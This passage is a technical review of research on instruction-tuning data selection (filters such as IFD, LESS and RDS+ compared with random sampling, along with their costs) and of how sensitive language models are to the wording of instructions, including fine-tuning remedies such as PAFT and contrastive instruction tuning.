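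GPT-4 rated the filtered model's answers above those of the full Alpaca model on all four sets of test prompts, and above those of a model trained on 9,229 random examples. In a human study with 160 prompts, the filtered model won 63 comparisons against the full Alpaca model, tied 64 and lost 33. The benchmark results for the 7-billion-parameter model are closer.

| Benchmark | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 | All 52,002 |
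|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

The filtered set beats the random sample in every comparison, but the difference on HumanEval is only one of 164 problems. On MMLU, the full dataset does best. The comparison uses only one random sample, which the human study didn't include. The filter removed 88 per cent of the coding examples, compared with 82 per cent of the whole dataset. The filtered model showed no advantage in coding when GPT-4 judged the models skill by skill.

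### How the methods score an example

Rating examples with an LLM requires only a prompt and a capable model. The other common methods use a language model's probabilities, gradients or internal activations.

The simplest filter uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. The developer computes the loss of each example under a base model and keeps either the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that the model has most to learn from them, or those in the middle. Garbled responses also have a high loss, so keeping the highest-loss examples can keep garbled ones.

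Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which Ming Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to separate a hard task from text that is simply hard to predict. It compares the loss on a response A with and without its instruction Q:

IFD = s(A | Q) / s(A)

Here s is the average loss per token of the response. A low ratio means the instruction made the response much easier to predict, so the model already knows how to follow it, while a high ratio means the instruction helped little. The developer first trains the model briefly on about 1,000 varied examples to give it some idea of what an instruction is, then scores the whole pool and keeps the examples with the highest ratios. Here is the calculation with made-up losses.

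| Instruction | Response | Loss alone | Loss with instruction | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | "Canberra." | 3.10 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Write a haiku about rain | A haiku about rain | 2.40 | 2.10 | 0.88 |
| Write a haiku about rain | "Canberra." | 3.10 | 3.40 | 1.10 |

The method would rank the haiku above the capital, as intended, but the mismatched pair scores highest. A cut-off at 1 would remove that pair, but a bad response that is roughly on topic could still score just below 1 and look like a valuable hard example.

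LESS, a method from Princeton, asks which training examples would lower the loss on a target task. Suppose v is an example of the target task and x a candidate for training. One step of gradient descent on x, with learning rate η, changes the loss on v by about

−η ∇L(x) · ∇L(v)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the loss on v falls. LESS first trains LoRA matrices on a small part of the pool and saves several checkpoints. At each one, it compresses the gradients and computes the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the update the optimizer would make for x. It then sums the similarities, weighted by the learning rate. Cosine similarity prevents an example from scoring highly just because its gradient is large.

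RDS+ also needs target examples but no gradients. It runs each example through a language model and averages the last layer's activations into a single vector, giving token i a weight proportional to i. In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because the model has processed more of the text by then. RDS+ then cycles through the target examples, each time adding the remaining pool example with the most similar vector, until the training set is full.

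Another rule, which takes much less computation, is to choose the longest responses. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca. With GPT-4 as judge, this model won 46.3 per cent of comparisons against a model trained on LIMA's data and lost 28.3 per cent. It also beat models trained on all of Alpaca and on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated highest. Most of the longest examples had a ChatGPT rating of only 3.5, so the two rules select very different data.

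LLM judges tend to favour long responses, but length bias can't explain the whole result. When the researchers forced the competing models to write longer responses, the judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. It also beat the full Alpaca model in 71 per cent of 425 comparisons by people told to ignore length. However, 1,000 long responses contain far more trainable tokens than 1,000 ordinary ones, so the model had more to learn from. The main comparisons also didn't include a random sample.

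### Random samples on larger pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six filters on two pools closer to the size that developers use: OpenHermes 2.5, with more than a million examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each filter selected 10,000 examples, and the researchers drew five random samples of the same size. They averaged each fine-tuned model's scores for reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and following instructions.

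| Pool and model | Five random samples | IFD | LESS | ZIP | Long examples | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 51.64 to 54.01 | 48.69 | 50.79 | 52.89 | 56.23 | 57.17 |
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | 57.04 to 59.26 | 55.13 | 55.50 | 58.76 | 58.20 | 59.73 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 52.79 to 54.35 | 53.08 | 53.52 | 54.59 | 55.51 | 54.58 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 7B | 58.52 to 59.55 | 57.43 | 53.81 | 60.50 | 58.58 | 61.65 |

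ZIP selects examples that compress badly together, because these repeat one another least. It did slightly better than all five random samples on WildChat but not on OpenHermes. IFD and LESS did worse than every random sample in three of the four settings. The instructions IFD selected on OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens, which the researchers attribute to the effect of length on perplexity. They later added a rule that selects long examples from every topic in the pool. This clearly helped Llama 3 but made no visible difference to Qwen2.

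The random samples differ by up to 2.4 points. A paper that compares its filter with a single random sample could therefore report a two-point gain only because that sample happened to score low.

Two parts of the study are less convincing. The researchers wanted a general-purpose model, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target for LESS. This removed the method's main advantage, so its poor scores don't show how it performs with a real target. They also report that no filter was significantly better than random selection, but their test grouped together scores from different benchmarks, which ranged from about 30 to more than 80. That spread would hide a difference of a few points between methods. The range of scores across the five random samples is better evidence of whether a filter beats random selection.

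In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used smaller pools, from Dolly's 15,000 examples to an Evol-Instruct set of 196,000, but tried more than 60 combinations of filter, dataset and sample size. They trained LLaMA-7B on each filtered sample and compared it with models trained on random samples. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. DEITA scores examples with a trained rating model and skips those too similar to ones already selected. Its lead shrank as the sample grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples.

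The other rankings changed with the set-up. On Dolly, IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples and the worst for choosing 10,000. A developer who tested the filters cheaply on the smaller size would have picked the wrong one. The benchmarks disagreed as well. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on the average of several similar tests, and a filter's results on AlpacaEval said little about its results on IFEval. (To save money, the researchers used only 300 AlpacaEval prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about three points, so some of these reversals may be chance.)

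### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests. The researchers started with all 5.8 million examples that had been candidates for Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. About 94 per cent of them came from FLAN and from OpenOrca, a set of GPT responses to FLAN prompts. Because the sources were uneven in size, the researchers used a balanced random sample as one baseline, drawing equally from each source until the smaller ones ran out.

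In the first two columns below, each method chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each of seven benchmarks. In the last column, each method chose one set of 326,000 examples for all seven. The scores are averages for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
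| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not run | Not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

When the pool grew from 200,000 examples to 5.8 million, RDS+ improved but IFD and the highest-loss rule got worse, even though a larger pool contains more good examples. Selecting 10,000 examples takes the top 5 per cent of the smaller pool but only the top 0.17 per cent of the larger one, so the selected examples have more extreme scores. This probably explains the difference, because a more extreme score means a closer match to the target with RDS+ but stranger text with the highest-loss rule.

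RDS+ beats random sampling by 9.4 points in the middle column, but the gain varies by benchmark. The GSM8K score rose from 16.5 to 33.9 and AlpacaEval from 29.0 to 53.5, while MMLU rose only from 45.3 to 47.5. Training on maths problems helps a model solve them, and the pool contained plenty. MMLU covers far more subjects, and the pool may contain little that teaches them.

RDS+ also had information that random sampling and IFD did not. For GSM8K, it started from eight worked problems of the same kind as the test, and for SQuAD, a reading test, from 500 training questions. The comparison is fair if a developer knows what the model is for and has a few examples. But because RDS+ used these examples to choose data, the 50.5 doesn't measure the general quality of that data. When one model had to do well on all seven benchmarks, the advantage over random sampling fell to 3.4 points.

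The researchers then replaced the benchmark examples with prompts from elsewhere. RDS+ averaged 47.8 with prompts from WildChat, about the same as random sampling, and 50.4 with prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests. The researchers concluded that a good set of target examples selects data that also works on unseen tasks, but their own results on the Tülu 3 pool contradict this. When they chose 939,000 examples from that pool for Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena Hard version averaged 67.3, against 74.7 for a balanced random sample. Selecting for chat had left out much of the data that was useful for other tests. The Arena Hard version had the best AlpacaEval score of all, 84.5, but scored 49.4 on TydiQA, which has questions in many languages, against 68.8 for the random sample.

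RDS+ averaged 76.1 when it used examples from all seven benchmarks to select data from the same pool. The official Tülu 3 mix, which Lambert and colleagues put together by hand over many rounds, averaged 73.3, below the random sample. They also wanted the mix to teach abilities that these benchmarks don't measure, such as refusing dangerous requests. The random scores are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs, so gaps of one or two points are uncertain.

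The results for IFD help explain why filtering succeeded in early studies and failed in later ones. A model trained on 326,000 examples selected with IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.2 for a model trained on a random sample, but it scored 17.0 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9 for the random sample. In AlpaGasus too, the filtered model did best when GPT-4 compared chat responses, but scored lower on MMLU than the model trained on the full dataset. A filter can select responses that a chat judge likes while removing data that other skills depend on, and studies that rely mainly on win rates would miss that loss.

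### What selection costs

Random sampling is almost free. The other methods require running a model on the whole pool, including the examples the developer then discards. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost in dollars and compared it with the cost of training on all the data.

| Dataset | LLM rating | DEITA | IFD | Training on all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | 3.70 | 9.98 | 32.07 | 5.20 |
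| Alpaca (52,000) | 12.66 | 33.80 | 111.15 | 15.60 |
| Evol-Instruct (196,000) | 50 | 130 | 427 | 216 |

For Alpaca, scoring the examples with IFD cost seven times as much as training on all of them. Filtering this way doesn't save money on a single run, but it can still make sense if the resulting model is better or if the developer will reuse the selected data many times. On all three datasets, LLM rating cost less than full training. Training on the selected examples adds to the cost of filtering, but only a little if the filter keeps a fifth of the data.

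Ivison and colleagues count computing operations instead. By their formula, LESS needs three gradient calculations for every example in the pool, while training on the whole pool for two epochs needs two. LESS therefore takes 50% more computation than the training it is meant to make unnecessary, so they didn't have enough compute to run it on 5.8 million examples.

RDS+ only has to read each example, but scoring the Tülu 3 pool still took 87 GPU-hours, while training on 10,000 examples takes about half an hour on one GPU. A developer who wants a set that small could instead use the scoring time to train on a far larger random sample. The researchers found that RDS+ was worth the extra computing time only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. Training on a selection of that size matched the average score from training on all 5.8 million examples, and training on more than a million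 selected examples did better than training on the whole pool.

The scoring model can also be smaller than the model being trained. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters selected the training data for eight models, their scores averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 when Llama 2 7B selected it. Llama 2 70B did no better than the 7B model, with an average of 62.4.

### What quality scores do to the mix of tasks

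A filter that rates each example separately can unintentionally change a dataset's balance. Djuhera and colleagues had this problem when they used their ratings of Tülu 3 and SmolTalk to build a combined dataset, TuluTalk. They first experimented on samples of about 100,000 examples from each collection. They kept single questions if the prompt was rated "excellent" and the response scored above average, and longer conversations if both received top marks, which left about 80,000 examples.

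Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.33 over 14 benchmarks when trained on this set, compared with 48.07 on the Tülu 3 sample and 48.88 on the SmolTalk sample. It did worse than with either sample at following instructions and on one of the two coding tests. The judge had given top marks to nearly all maths prompts but to far fewer requests for advice or ideas, so a strict cut-off removed a much larger share of those requests. Requests for information fell to 12 per cent of the data, from 25 per cent in Tülu 3 and 20 per cent in SmolTalk. Many of the removed examples would also have trained the model to follow detailed instructions.

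The researchers then slightly relaxed the cut-offs for the tasks that had lost the most examples, which brought back about 3,000. The table shows the effect on Llama.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 sample | Quality only (80,000) | Quality and task balance (83,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.88 | 66.64 | 69.45 |
| HumanEval | 50.61 | 48.76 | 51.22 |
| IFEval | 66.03 | 64.38 | 63.94 |
| Average of 14 | 48.07 | 48.33 | 48.55 |

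Maths and coding recovered, but instruction following did not. In SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, instruction following did recover, and the IFEval score rose from 49.19 to 52.50. The balanced version still scored slightly lower on average than the unfiltered SmolTalk sample for both models.

The recipe produced 808,000 examples when applied to the full collections. Llama averaged 51.62 after training on these, against 51.38 on SmolTalk and 50.32 on Tülu 3. The new set is 27 per cent smaller than SmolTalk and 14 per cent smaller than Tülu 3, so the recipe saves some training time without an obvious drop in scores. But the main experiments don't include a random mix of 808,000 examples from the two collections. Tülu 3 is mostly single questions and SmolTalk is mostly conversations, so combining them without the recipe might have produced the same small gain.

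Xia and colleagues found a similar problem with balance on OpenHermes. They grouped the pool by topic and chose the highest-scoring examples within each group instead of from the whole pool. For Llama 3, this raised the average score of a filter that selects examples with a high total loss from 47.59 to 52.52. Grouping usually helped the other three filters too, but none of the four then beat the average random sample, which scored 53.0 for Llama 3 and 58.1 for Qwen2. A random sample already keeps the pool's mix of topics, so much of the benefit of grouping came from correcting an imbalance that the filter had caused.

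### The length of the response relative to the prompt

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested whether any simple property of an example predicts how useful it is. They compared total length, the ratio of response length to prompt length, how rare the words in the response are, and how closely the response matches the prompt in meaning. For each property, they sorted the examples from Natural Instructions or FLAN and split them into three parts with equal numbers of tokens. They then trained Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on each part, for a total of 48 runs.

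The response ratio was the most reliable predictor. With both models and both datasets, training on examples with long responses and short prompts led to a lower validation loss than training on the other parts. Closeness in meaning also seemed to work on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle third did best. About half of FLAN's high-ratio examples were in that middle third. To separate the two properties, the researchers removed the high-ratio examples and sorted the rest again, and the middle third lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the closest match in meaning hardly changed the results for response ratio.

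The ratio of response length to prompt length might matter because the loss mask usually excludes the prompt. A 100-token prompt with a 10-token response gives the model 10 tokens to learn from, while a 10-token prompt with a 100-token response gives it 100, and both use 110 tokens of the budget. High-ratio examples may therefore help just because more of their tokens count toward the loss, even if they are no better written.

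The study ran each configuration with only one seed and on a tenth of each dataset, so the ranking could change with repetition or longer training. An LLM judge's scores for the models' responses overlapped heavily, so the clearest evidence is the validation loss. However, Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's loss on held-out examples rose while its responses improved. The study also compared the three parts with one another, not with a random sample, so it gives developers a promising rule to test but doesn't show that the rule beats random selection.

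Necula and colleagues advise against using the ratio as a universal filter because it would discard short answers that are correct and useful. A model that has to label emails or answer multiple-choice questions needs examples with short answers.

### When filtering pays

The case for filtering is strongest when a developer wants to train one ability and has examples of it. Given eight worked maths problems, RDS+ doubled the GSM8K score without using more training examples. For a general assistant, the developer has to supply examples of every ability that matters, including routine ones, or the filter will favour the abilities the examples cover.

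Filtering for quality should help more when the pool is worse. Suppose a filter removes 80 per cent of the bad examples and mistakenly removes 20 per cent of the good ones. In a pool where half the examples are bad, it cuts their share from 50 to 20 per cent. In a pool where a tenth are bad, it cuts their share only from 10 to just under 3 per cent, while losing the same fraction of the good examples. This may partly explain why AlpaGasus beat a random sample of Alpaca, which had many errors, while similar methods struggled on newer collections that their makers had already cleaned. Blank responses, exact duplicates and test questions are worth removing from any pool, because a script can find them quickly and with few mistakes.

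If training on the whole dataset is feasible, it is often the better choice. In all four of Xia and colleagues' settings, it did better than every random sample of 10,000 examples. Only two selected sets beat it, both with Llama 3 on WildChat, and one of them by just 0.01 points. The full runs took far longer, however. A developer who can't train on everything should probably begin with a random sample balanced across sources or topics, then test whether a filter improves on it.

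Comparing a filter with random sampling requires several random samples with the same number of training tokens as the filtered set, and benchmarks that cover more than chat. At Ivison and colleagues' training speed, training on five random samples of 10,000 examples would take only about two and a half GPU-hours. The final comparison should use the intended amount of data, since the best filter for selecting 5,000 Dolly examples was the worst for selecting 10,000.

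## How much does the wording of an instruction change the result?

For small or older models, rewording an instruction can move a benchmark score by tens of points. For recent instruction-tuned models with about 8 billion parameters, careful tests often find a spread of only one or two points, although answers to individual questions still change. Fine-tuning can greatly narrow the spread in small models. In larger ones, the effect may depend on which instruction the developer trains with.

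Instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation of a model's score across different wordings of the same task:

S = √[ Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)² / (K − 1) ]

Here mᵢ is the score with wording i, m̄ is the average score and K is the number of wordings. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about capitals under each of four wordings.

| Wording | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Name the capital of the country. | 80 |
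| What is the country's capital? | 84 |
| Which city is the capital? | 76 |
| State the seat of government. | 60 |

The average is 75, so the differences from it are 5, 9, 1 and −15. Their squares add up to 332. Dividing by 3 gives 110.7, and the square root of that is S, 10.5 points. Without the last wording, S would be 4.0, so one bad instruction can account for most of its value.

Some researchers instead report the gap between the best and worst wordings' scores, which is 24 points here. That gap tends to grow as they try more wordings. Neither measure shows whether the model gets the same questions right with every wording. Two wordings that each produce 80 correct answers count as equal even if the model fails on different questions.

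### Colons, spaces and unfamiliar instructions

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much results varied when a prompt kept its meaning and only its layout changed: spaces, capital letters, separators such as colons, and the numbering of options. The tests covered 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76. GPT-3.5, an instruction-tuned model, had a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 layouts and a largest gap of 56.

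Here are some of the bigger effects of a single change.

| Change to the layout | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3 | 82.6 |
| Add a space after each double colon | 7.6 | 63.8 |
| Put "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| Put "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals | 37.2 | 44.1 |

In the first row, the model had to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Guessing would get about a quarter right, so a score of 4.3 suggests that the colons pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

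In the last two rows, capitals hurt on one task and helped on another, which is why general rules about layout don't work. A layout that suits one model may not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout in 14 per cent of cases. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a later test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrases also changed the models' ranking.

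Instruction tuning should make a model less sensitive to wording, since it trains the model on many instructions. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested whether this holds for wordings the model has not seen. They had 36 graduate students write new instructions for MMLU and BIG-Bench tasks, then compared each model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on instructions from its training data. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they switched to the new wordings.

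| Model | MMLU | Question answering | Yes-or-no tasks | Several categories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |

The overall losses average 3.8 points. The accompanying text gives more than five points, and 6.9 for the larger Flan-T5, which doesn't match these figures. Scores also varied more between wordings with new instructions. For Flan-T5 11B, the standard deviation was 2.1 points with familiar instructions and 5.2 with new ones.

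MMLU scores hardly changed, perhaps because the students' instructions for it were close to the ones in the training data. Sun and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the instructions and found that instructions farther from the training ones tended to do worse, but the relationship was weak. Flan-T5 11B also did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The question and its answer options often reveal the task, so the model may have been using the instruction mainly to identify the format.

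### The same models before and after fine-tuning

Comparing finished models doesn't show how fine-tuning changed them. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured models before and after training on one task, judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query.

Choi trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with LoRA on 10,000 query-passage pairs for three epochs. Every example in a run had the same instruction, either a short one that asked whether the passage "answers the query" or a long one that also defined relevance and ruled out passages that merely share the topic. Choi ran each combination with three seeds.

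For the test, each model ranked 100 candidate passages per query under ten paraphrases of the instruction, none identical to a training instruction. A passage's score was the log probability of "Relevant" minus that of "Irrelevant", so the model didn't have to generate any text. The quality measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant passages come first in the top ten.

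| Measure | Model | Before training | After short instruction | After long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average nDCG@10 | 1.7B | 0.3745 | 0.5244 | 0.5015 |
| | 4B | 0.6383 | 0.7240 | 0.7096 |
| | 8B | 0.7096 | 0.7405 | 0.7293 |
| Sensitivity S | 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| | 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| | 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Training reduced the 1.7B and 4B models' sensitivity to wording by 54 to 71 per cent, and all four reductions are statistically reliable. The weakest wordings gained the most. Before training, the 1.7B model scored 0.2003 with the plainest paraphrase ("Does the passage answer the query?" plus the two labels) and 0.4754 with the best one. After training on the short instruction, its scores ranged from 0.4801 to 0.5547.

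At 8B, sensitivity fell after training on the short instruction and rose after training on the long one. To see whether chance could explain this, Choi redrew the test queries at random 10,000 times and recalculated the results each time.

| Quantity at 8B | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change with short instruction | −0.0039 | −0.0151 to +0.0032 |
| Change with long instruction | +0.0063 | −0.0073 to +0.0166 |
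| Difference between the two changes | +0.0103 | +0.0021 to +0.0173 |

Both changes have intervals that include zero, so neither is reliable alone. The difference between them is reliable because the uncertain starting value cancels:

(S_long − S_before) − (S_short − S_before) = S_long − S_short

Suppose one redrawn set of queries gives 0.020 before training, 0.010 after the short instruction and 0.021 after the long one, and another gives 0.009, 0.008 and 0.018. Between the two sets, the change for the short instruction moves from −0.010 to −0.001, and the change for the long one from +0.001 to +0.009. The gap between the trained models is 0.011 in one set and 0.010 in the other. (These numbers are invented, but Choi's intervals follow the same logic.)

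The gap appeared with all three seeds and with a third training instruction, which had a shorter definition of relevance and left sensitivity 0.0106 higher than the short instruction did. This may be because the short instruction was closer to the test, rather than because detailed instructions make a model more brittle. In both of the test paraphrases that Choi prints, the task is to judge whether the passage answers the query, as it is in the short instruction.

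Much of the rise with the long instruction also comes from one paraphrase, again the plainest. The 8B model got slightly worse on it while improving on nearly all the others. Without that paraphrase, S calculated from the average scores over the three seeds is about 0.013 both before and after training. The short instruction still does better, at about 0.007. Choi's intervals account for the choice of queries but not the choice of paraphrases, so another ten paraphrases could give different results.

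Other models of similar size gave mixed results. Gemma-2-9B went from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with the short instruction and 0.0083 with the long one. This matches the pattern for Qwen3-8B, but the interval for the difference includes zero. Mistral-7B went from 0.0174 to 0.0165 with the short instruction and 0.0155 with the long one. The long instruction did slightly better, but this difference could also be due to chance.

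### Does the model change its answer, or does the scoring miss it?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method picks the option label with the highest probability. This can go wrong when a model would naturally start with "The answer is B". The bare token "B" then has a low probability as the first word, and small accidental differences between the labels can decide the result. For written answers, a script that checks for an exact phrase may reject a correct synonym.

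Hua and colleagues instead let the models write their answers and had an LLM judge compare them with the correct ones. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored from 25 to 90 per cent under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, which fell to 0.5 points under the judge. (The paper gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation; 1.7 would fit.) The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the scoring script already recognised equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference.

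People checked a sample of the answers and largely agreed with the judge. In their check, 27 per cent of the questions had answers that were right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48 per cent. Hua and colleagues take the results as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. This fairly describes the average scores, but someone who asks a question in only one wording may still get a wrong answer that another wording would have avoided.

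Choi's second task complicates the argument for written answers. Qwen3-8B had to judge whether products matched a shopping query. Choi scored the same models both by the label they wrote and by the label to which they assigned the higher probability.

| Scoring method | S before training | S after instruction 1 | S after instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
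| More probable label | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Training appears to raise sensitivity under the first method but not under the second. Formatting errors can't explain this, because the model wrote a valid label 99.8 per cent of the time, and average accuracy was almost the same under both methods.

The differences are small, though, and Choi gives confidence intervals only for the passage task. The accuracies before training are all consistent with a test set of 600 products, in which three answers would change accuracy by 0.005. The ten test wordings also included the two training instructions. After training on instruction 1, the model scored 0.703 with that wording and between 0.657 and 0.683 with the others. If we leave out the training wording, S calculated from the average scores falls from about 0.0125 before training to about 0.0085 after. It still rises after training on instruction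 10.

Hua and colleagues have good evidence that crude scoring can make fairly stable models look far more sensitive to wording than they are. They didn't fine-tune any models, so their results don't show what training on a single wording does. Choi's product task shows that a change in sensitivity can depend on the scoring method even when almost every answer is valid, but the test is too small to show which method is better. Some older work also found sensitivity without rigid matching. In Sclar and colleagues' experiments, 24 per cent of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least five points when the script matched the start of the answer, and 11 per cent did when it ranked the options by probability.

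The paraphrases can also be flawed. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, had language models reword 11,469 trivia questions. One rewording asks at which "geographical location" the Blue and White Niles meet, where the original asked for the city. A model that doesn't answer "Khartoum" to the reworded question hasn't necessarily misunderstood it. The capitals example has the same flaw, since the Dutch capital is Amsterdam but the government sits in The Hague.

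### Why wording matters inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the fact that a model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, h, which changes from layer to layer. If two prompts with the same meaning produce lists that differ by Δh, the log probability of the next token differs by approximately

Δ log p ≈ ∇ log p · Δh

and the size of this difference can't exceed the length of the gradient times the length of Δh. If the model brought equivalent prompts close together, Δh would shrink and the answers would have to agree. In Llama-3.2-3B, it grew from almost zero to about 70 over the layers. An image classifier that Liu and Chu examined mostly did the opposite and gathered pictures of the same class together.

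The comparison with the image classifier isn't quite fair. The classifier's distances are between vectors scaled to length 1, which can never be more than 2 apart, so the language model's vectors evidently weren't scaled. Some of the growth could be because vectors are longer in later layers. A high upper limit also doesn't prove that the probabilities differ much. The better evidence is that sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced Δh to zero at one layer.

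In a comparison on models with up to 4 billion parameters, typing errors changed the internal representation most, followed by stray spaces and capitals, and then by paraphrases. A typing error often breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. A model can give the same answer even when its internal representation is quite different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that training on damaged instructions did little harm.

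Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how much each group of words in a question adds to the model's score for the correct answer by hiding the words in every possible combination. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner, which neither word does alone. The researchers then made a small change to the template and measured these effects again. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of the important effects reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

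Across 50 open models, four things went with lower sensitivity on this measure:

- instruction or chat tuning
- more parameters
- a dense design, in which every parameter takes part in every computation, instead of a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network
- worked examples in the prompt, where the first example usually helped most

All four mainly steadied the effects of small groups of words, which were already the most stable, while the effects of large groups remained erratic. Qin and colleagues attribute the first factor to SFT, but released chat models have often also been trained with reinforcement learning, so comparing them with base models can't separate its effect from that of SFT. Choi's results at 1.7B and 4B are better evidence that SFT alone can reduce sensitivity, at least on the task it teaches.

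*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average performance also varied less in performance under stylistic edits. This may be partly because a score near 100 per cent has little room to vary.

### Training on many wordings

The most direct remedy is to train the model on several wordings of each task, as FLAN and T0 did. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) apply this to fine-tuning on a single task. Their method, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, uses ten language models to write a large set of prompts for the task and sets aside a ninth of them for testing. Training uses one randomly chosen prompt for a fixed number of steps, then switches to another. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five tests of reasoning and reading.

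| Prompts used in training | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.24 | 8.38 |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.86 | 4.78 |
| One prompt chosen by the ZOPO search method | 83.32 | 3.61 |
| Many prompts (PAFT) | 87.57 | 1.57 |

PAFT was both the most accurate and the most stable. Its largest gain in stability was on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, where the standard deviation fell from 7.97 with the human-written prompt to 0.81 with PAFT. The evaluation was fairly easy in one respect, though, because the task was the same as in training and the same ten models had written both the training and the test prompts.

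Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN) adds a second loss that acts on the model's internal representations. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, pair each example with a copy that has the same input and answer but a reworded instruction. They also compare it with examples that have the same instruction but a different input and answer. The extra loss is

L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ⁻/τ) ) ]

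where s⁺ is the similarity between the example and its reworded copy, each sⱼ⁻ is its similarity to one of the different examples, and τ is 0.05. With a single different example and both similarities at 0.80, the loss is 0.69. If the similarity to the reworded copy rises to 0.90, the loss drops to 0.13. Training therefore pulls rewordings together and pushes different examples apart.

Yan and colleagues continued training Alpaca on 52,000 FLAN examples and reworded copies of them, using contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN). On known tasks with new instructions, CoIN raised accuracy by a reported average of 2.5 points over ordinary training on the same data, and by 4.4 points when the test replaced words in the instruction. The standard deviation across instructions fell by 1.2 to 2.5 points. On unaltered instructions, most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which raised accuracy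 from 52.0 to 69.2 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for CoIN.

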